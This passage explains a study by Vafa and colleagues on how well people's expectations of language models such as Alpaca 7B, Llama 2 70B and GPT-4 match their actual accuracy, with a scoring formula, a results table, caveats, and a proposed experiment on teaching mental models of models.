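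These expectations can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user learns this and gives it only arithmetic questions. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user reasonably assumes that it can do all three. If that user asks equal numbers of each type of question, the second model gets two thirds of its questions right, while the first gets all of its questions right.

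To measure this for real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched each model's results:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's confidence that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A larger α gives more weight to doubting the model when it is wrong. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α is 1 for a user who needs 50% confidence and 99 for one who needs 99%. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the highest possible value was 1. These are the results for three of the eight models:

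| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score for users who needed 50% confidence and the worst for users who needed 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last column is only 0.013 and comes from 500 question pairs, so it could be due to chance. Vafa and colleagues also estimated people's confidence with BERT instead of asking participants about each model's answers.

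More strikingly, people would badly misjudge every model. With an α of 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. A score of about 0.38 means they would be roughly 60% confident in wrong answers. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

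Vafa and colleagues didn't teach participants any picture of how models work, so their study doesn't show whether one would help. They suggest studying interfaces that help people see where a model performs well. An experiment on mental models could randomly assign people to read a page on the ghost picture, a page on the simulated-character picture, or only a table of the model's error rates by subject. They would all then forecast the model's success on questions drawn at random from ordinary use. A picture would be worth teaching for this purpose only if its readers forecast better than the people who had just the table.
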